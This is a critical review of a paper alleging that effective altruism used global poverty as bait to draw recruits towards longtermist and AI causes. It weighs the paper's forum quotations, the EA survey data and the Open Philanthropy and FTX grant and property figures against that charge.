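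The most damaging testimony comes from an anonymous member who had worked for an EA organisation. In 2017 this person reported hearing people say, with a wink, that poverty was "just what we do to get people in the door". Sam Hilton, who had organised EA groups, wrote in 2020 that he had come across concerns about a bait-and-switch. Gleiberman says that some recruits "felt tricked", but these two were passing on what others had said or feared, and she quotes nobody who says it happened to them. This may be because she looked on the EA Forum, where people who felt cheated and left had less reason to keep posting than people who were glad to have changed their minds.

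Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article cited the paper to support a charge of bait-and-switch. Gleiberman comes close to making that charge herself. After quoting the complaints, she writes that "it is not a stretch to find truth in these claims", and she later refers to "the bait-and-switch dynamic" as a fact. Her conclusion that leaders saw poverty work as merely a first step in converting recruits amounts to much the same accusation. But the charge holds only if recruiters used poverty to move people to another cause and hid that purpose from them. Utilitymonster's advice was to do this, while EA Hub's guidance was an attempt to prevent it.

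### What the surveys measured

Unlike quotations, surveys can show how common a view was. The EA Survey is a regular online questionnaire for members. In 2017 its organisers asked more than 300 individuals and groups to share it, so it reached people who were still in touch with the movement and willing to answer.

Gleiberman quotes Hurford and Barnett's conclusion from the 2017 survey that new members typically start with poverty and later branch out. Newcomers in 2017 did favour poverty work more than veterans did, but Gleiberman does not mention that, according to the same article, Hurford and Barnett had found the opposite in 2015. If poverty was the bait throughout the years of mass outreach, newcomers in 2015 should have been the strongest supporters of poverty work. The reversal suggests that the difference between new and old members depends partly on who happens to join in a given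 year.

The 2019 survey is more useful because it asked people whether they had changed their minds. According to the *EA Survey 2019 Series*, global poverty was still the most popular single cause, but when respondents had to choose one broad area, the long-term future came first with 41%. These results are compatible because the long-term future category combines several causes that compete with one another in a longer list, so the same survey could support describing EA as mainly about poverty or mainly about the future.

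In the same survey, Rethink Priorities found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. The summary doesn't include the share who did both, but it must be between 11% and 54% of those who changed, or about 5% to 23% of all respondents. So some members had made the shift that Gleiberman describes, and it was possibly common, but most had not.

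Groups more involved in effective altruism gave less priority to poverty and climate change and more to longtermist causes. Rethink Priorities warned readers not to overinterpret this difference, because the survey measured people's priorities imperfectly and could not capture everything that influenced those priorities.

Gleiberman makes little use of the surveys of leaders. She cites Aaron Gertler's 2019 report on a survey of priorities at the Leaders' Forum only to show that the forum exists. CEA organises the forum, so the survey covers the people whom CEA regards as leaders, the group her argument is about. She also cites a 2020 post by Todd, without its figures, to support her statement that EA is what its founders and leaders say it is. The post's title makes a different claim, that leaders' priorities "represent the core of the community". If Todd was right, Gleiberman is justified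 in treating leaders and highly engaged members as one group. But figures from 2019 or 2020 would not show what the founders put first in 2012, or whether leaders who ranked AI highest also valued poverty work for its own sake.

### Why a gap does not prove conversion

Suppose that 100 people join EA, and 60 of them care most about poverty and 40 about AI. Over five years, two-thirds of the poverty group and a quarter of the AI group leave. That leaves 20 people who favour poverty work and 30 who favour AI. The share who favour AI has risen from 40% to 60%, although nobody has changed their mind.

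Gleiberman notes, citing a 2020 comment by Denise Melchin, that many people who at first resisted the turn to AI seem to have drifted away since 2018, while keeping their old view of EA. She does not consider how this affects her argument. If people left because of the turn to AI, their departures made the core look more devoted to AI even though they had not changed their minds.

Recruits also differ from year to year, as the reversal between 2015 and 2017 suggests. In a footnote to its overview of the models, CEA said it had begun to focus on people already inclined towards EA's ideas, because inclinations were harder to change than awareness. This approach is closer to selecting people than to converting them. Not everyone came to EA through an interest in poverty. A president of Harvard's undergraduate group told The Harvard Crimson, in *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, that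 he had discovered EA in the comments under a YouTube video about veganism.

The definition of the core may widen the gap further. People who work for an EA organisation count as core, so if more of the jobs are in AI safety, more people who care about AI will qualify. A teacher who has given a tenth of her salary to malaria charities for ten years may still count only as a contributor.

The 2019 survey and several of the forum accounts show that many members changed their minds. Gregory Lewis, a long-standing member, argued in 2018 that the most involved people favoured AI because they had better access to the arguments, which he thought were correct. Gleiberman quotes him as an example of condescension towards those who work on poverty, but he was also offering a rival explanation, that people changed their minds because they found the case convincing. The survey figures fit his explanation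 and Gleiberman's equally well.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow people from their first contact with EA, record which cause they favoured each year, and keep questioning those who left. Comparing people who joined in the same year would remove differences between yearly cohorts. The 2019 question about changing causes is a poor substitute because it relies on memory and reaches only those who stayed. To learn whether anyone had misled recruits, which even a complete record of changed minds would not show, researchers would also need to ask recruits what they had heard about the movement's priorities when they joined, and compare groups that talked only about poverty with groups that mentioned AI from the first meeting.

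## Grants from Open Philanthropy and the FTX funds

Grants are a useful check on what leaders said, because a funder has to choose between causes. One of Gleiberman's three methods is "funding-pattern analysis", which she describes as a "follow-the-money" exercise. She ends the paper by urging readers to look at "how funding is actually distributed". But she cites individual grants, mostly in footnotes, and gives no totals by cause or by year.

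Her reference list contains twenty grants from Open Philanthropy, which add up to $43,786,469.

| Purpose | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and renovating Wytham Abbey | 1 | $22,805,823 |
| Shared offices on Harvard Square | 1 | $8,875,000 |
| Shared offices for biosecurity work in Boston | 1 | $5,318,000 |
| European summer programme for teenagers | 3 | $5,565,000 |
| Other offices, and student groups in London | 2 | $695,000 |
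| University courses | 11 | $432,646 |
| EA lessons at a school debate camp | 1 | $95,000 |

Buildings and offices account for 86% of the money. The Harvard Square grant covers five years and the Boston grant covers three. The course grants are much smaller, between $10,350 and $85,000 each, and paid lecturers to develop courses on subjects such as forecasting, existential risk and longtermism.

The grants for teenagers and students matter more to Gleiberman's argument than their size suggests, because she sees them as the start of a career path into longtermist work. She describes a 17-year-old who, within about a year of joining, had attended the European summer programme and won an Open Philanthropy scholarship for a full undergraduate degree. The student had also received a $50,000 fellowship and a grant to leave school early and study in the Oxford building where CEA had its offices.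 Gleiberman doesn't say how many other teenagers received similar support.

### Who paid for the buildings

Gleiberman's best original research is on property. The title deeds she got from the land registry show that CEA paid £14,854,000 for Wytham Abbey and £1,450,000 for the Lakeside Guest House, a bed-and-breakfast in a Victorian mansion in Oxford. She also checked county records for an inn in Berkeley, California, and a company register for a Czech château.

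These records are the firmest evidence in the paper, since they don't depend on anyone's candour or on how a researcher reads a forum post. They establish the owner and, for the Oxford properties, the price, but not who provided the money or why. CEA's failure to confirm the purchases when Gleiberman asked looks bad, although the abbey purchase was not a complete secret. One of her sources for it is a New Yorker profile of MacAskill from August 2022, two months before she wrote to CEA. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the approximate price on the EA Forum that December.

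Open Philanthropy dated its grant for the abbey December 2021 but didn't add it to its public database until February 2023, ten months after CEA bought the abbey. Anyone who searched the database in 2022 would have missed the largest grant on Gleiberman's list. She does not report how long other grants took to appear, so it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy held this one back or was slow in general.

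Gleiberman writes that the movement spent over $44 million on properties for retreats, workshops and conferences. The five prices she lists add up to about $42.5 million at the exchange rate she uses for the abbey. With the renovation and running costs she mentions, the total is about $51 million.

The $44 million total also combines several buyers and funders, so it does not measure Open Philanthropy's spending. Open Philanthropy paid for the abbey, which cost about $19 million. The château cost about $3.5 million, and Gleiberman cites a Czech news report that traces the money to Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation. The other three properties cost about $20 million together, and she names their buyers but not their source of funds. The most expensive of the three was the Berkeley inn, which the team behind LessWrong bought for about $16.5 million.

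### The missing total

Readers need Open Philanthropy's total giving to interpret the $43.8 million, which was a small part of it. Karnofsky and Berger (2022), in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, reported more than $400 million in grants for 2021. Alexander Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, reported over $650 million for 2022. Seventeen of the twenty grants date from those two years, and they add up to $42.9 million, or about 4% of the total for that period.

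Over the same two years, according to Berger, the funder allocated $650 million to charities that GiveWell recommends, about fifteen times as much. A single grant of $48.8 million, for treating drinking water with chlorine in Malawi, was larger than all twenty grants in Gleiberman's list combined.

Berger also says that about 70% of all the money the funder had given through 2022 went to "global health and wellbeing" and 30% to longtermist work. He doesn't divide the 30% between AI, other catastrophic risks and building the EA community. But since the funder gave at least $1.05 billion in 2021 and 2022 alone, its longtermist grants must have come to at least $315 million, seven times the sum of the grants Gleiberman lists. A total would therefore have helped her case as well as hurt it, because hundreds of millions of dollars for the long-term future are better evidence of a funder's priorities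 than one manor house is.

Gleiberman could not have used Berger's split, which he published a month after her paper. But Open Philanthropy labels the grants in its database with an amount and a focus area, so she could have added them up herself. A single page of the database includes both $2,320,000 to a video studio, for building the field of catastrophic risk, and $14,006,277 to Evidence Action, under GiveWell-recommended charities.

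The 70% figure is limited as evidence about poverty because the funder's "global health and wellbeing" work also includes farm animal welfare. The GiveWell allocations are a safer measure.

A cause's share of a funder's spending can differ from the priority the funder gives it. Berger explains that longtermist spending had been limited mainly by the number and size of good opportunities. Suppose a funder with a $400 million budget ranks AI first but can find only $100 million of promising AI projects. It will spend the rest on other causes, and AI will look like a minor interest in its accounts.

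Open Philanthropy's assets lost almost half their value in 2022. It cut its planned allocation to GiveWell's charities from $500 million to $350 million, while its longtermist spending grew. Gleiberman could fairly cite this as a sign that longtermist work had gained priority, but $350 million was still more than Open Philanthropy had given the charities the year before.

### Giving since 2022

Support for GiveWell's charities then dropped sharply. Open Philanthropy planned $300 million for 2023 to 2025, less than it had allocated for 2022 alone. After the funder became Coefficient Giving, it committed another $175 million for 2026, as its newsletter writer Jeremy Klemin reported. In July 2026, it raised its near-term commitment to $1 billion, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

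Spending on AI has grown quickly too. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts the amount for people and farm animals at more than $400 million. That sum also covers campaigns for more housing in California, so the share for the global poor was smaller. For catastrophic risks, its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives figures of $351 million for AI safety, security and building up the field, more than double the 2024 figure, and $65 million for biosecurity. Health and wellbeing thus received roughly two-fifths of the money in 2025, and AI roughly a third.

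In 2026 the balance may have tipped towards AI. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI work that year, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. One $160 million grant, to a new AI alignment research organisation, is more than three times the total of the grants in Gleiberman's list.

This growth fits her view that the movement's money was heading towards AI. It also fits Coefficient Giving's explanation that AI has advanced rapidly and that systems able to transform society may arrive sooner than many experts had expected. In the Coefficient Giving letter, Berger writes that he worked mostly on global health and was "initially skeptical" that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He has no obvious reason to exaggerate his doubts in a letter that calls for urgency about AI. If his account is accurate,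 the person who now runs the movement's largest funder did not at first share the priorities that Gleiberman attributes to the movement's core.

### The FTX money

Bankman-Fried became a major donor shortly before FTX collapsed in November 2022. Gleiberman's appendix lists both the FTX Foundation and the FTX Future Fund, and gives the Future Fund's purpose as "longtermism". In the text she discusses only the foundation's activities. It paid for EA members to live in the Bahamas for several months while working remotely on EA projects, and it funded a summer programme on machine learning safety. It also backed a contest with five prizes of $100,000 for blogs that promoted EA and longtermism. By her account the contest seems to have ended before anyone won, so it is evidence only of what the foundation planned to spend.

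Gleiberman gives no total for either body and no breakdown of the Future Fund's grants. A breakdown would show how the fund ranked AI against causes such as pandemics, but not how Bankman-Fried ranked AI against poverty, because a longtermist fund excludes most poverty work by design. A researcher would need accounts for all of his giving to learn that.

The Future Fund is good evidence that a very rich donor made the long-term future a priority in 2022. He funded it openly as a longtermist project, so it is poor evidence that he concealed this priority. When FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited the fund's affected grantees to apply for money. Berger was equally open about the purpose of that money, listing the programme under community growth "with a focus on longtermism".

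### What the money says about motives

The spending on members clashes with what the movement used to tell donors. Toby Ord once asked whether the price of a cinema ticket would help people in poor countries as much as bed nets would. In 2016 Dylan Matthews, a journalist sympathetic to EA, attacked a large gift for graduate scholarships at Stanford, asking why helping 100 elite students was better than saving thousands of lives. Six years later Open Philanthropy was paying for promising teenagers to attend university. Gleiberman is most persuasive when she sets these earlier statements beside the later spending. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours conceded in 2022 that members had used frugality as a signal of altruism and that "that signal no longer works".

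A change in spending does not prove that the earlier appeals were insincere. In 2012 the movement had little money, and a student who skipped the cinema could make a noticeable difference to a charity's budget. By 2022 it had billionaires, and its leaders thought they were short of skilled people. Someone could recommend bed nets in 2012 and salaries in 2022 on the same principle, but would still owe an explanation to donors who had given up small pleasures and later read about spending on a manor house.

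The source of the money also matters. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the abbey, gets its money mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, not from people who gave a tenth of their salaries to fight malaria. CEA's EA Funds are a more awkward case, because they take donations from the public and have paid for members' therapy, coaching and health care. Gleiberman cites a forum user who asked in 2021 why donations were paying for individual members' health care. That was a reasonable complaint about value for money, but those donors had given to improve the long-term future, so nobody had diverted their money from the poor.

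The grants to poverty charities are the main evidence against the claim that leaders saw poverty work merely as a first step in converting recruits, because most of this money went where there was nobody to recruit. In 2022, for instance, Open Philanthropy gave $13.7 million for cash payments to encourage vaccination in Nigeria. It also ran a $150 million competition to fund other grantmakers' programmes. Devex reported that the Gates Foundation would receive $65 million of this, to help meet demand for cholera vaccine and to support a trial of a new tuberculosis vaccine.

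Some members did value poverty giving because it protected EA's reputation. But a funder that wanted only a good reputation could have bought one for much less than $650 million in two years. Gleiberman cannot easily reply that the grants reflected the funder's priorities and not the leaders', because her definition of core EA includes the funders.

Some of the recruitment money is also evidence against the idea that giving to the poor is meant as a step towards AI safety. Since 2022 Coefficient Giving has made over 60 grants, worth more than $30 million, through a programme on effective giving and careers. Part of the programme persuades people to donate to global health charities, and those donations are the intended result.

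Another explanation for the mixture of grants is that the funder divides its budget among several moral views, which Berger calls "worldviews". A donor who is unsure how much weight future people deserve might sincerely support both bed nets and AI safety, instead of giving everything to the cause favored by whichever view seems slightly more likely. This explains the large sums on each side better than the idea of bait does. It doesn't show which cause any particular leader thought most important, and in 2023 Open Philanthropy was already reconsidering how to divide the money.

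However Open Philanthropy ranked its causes in private, it made its interest in AI public. Gleiberman cites four posts that Holden Karnofsky published on its website in 2016, the year it made AI safety a priority. One presents the risks from advanced AI as a "philanthropic opportunity". The title of another, "Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About", suggests that he came to the subject gradually. People who knew EA only from articles about malaria nets may never have seen these posts, but a reporter who looked up the movement's largest funder could have found them.

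The grants are also too recent to show what CEA's founders prioritised in 2012. The earliest of the twenty dates from 2017, and all but three are from 2021 or 2022. CEA's first budgets would be better evidence, especially if they showed how CEA divided staff time between Giving What We Can and work on existential risk. Gleiberman collected organisations' tax forms and audited accounts, but she doesn't include such figures for those years.
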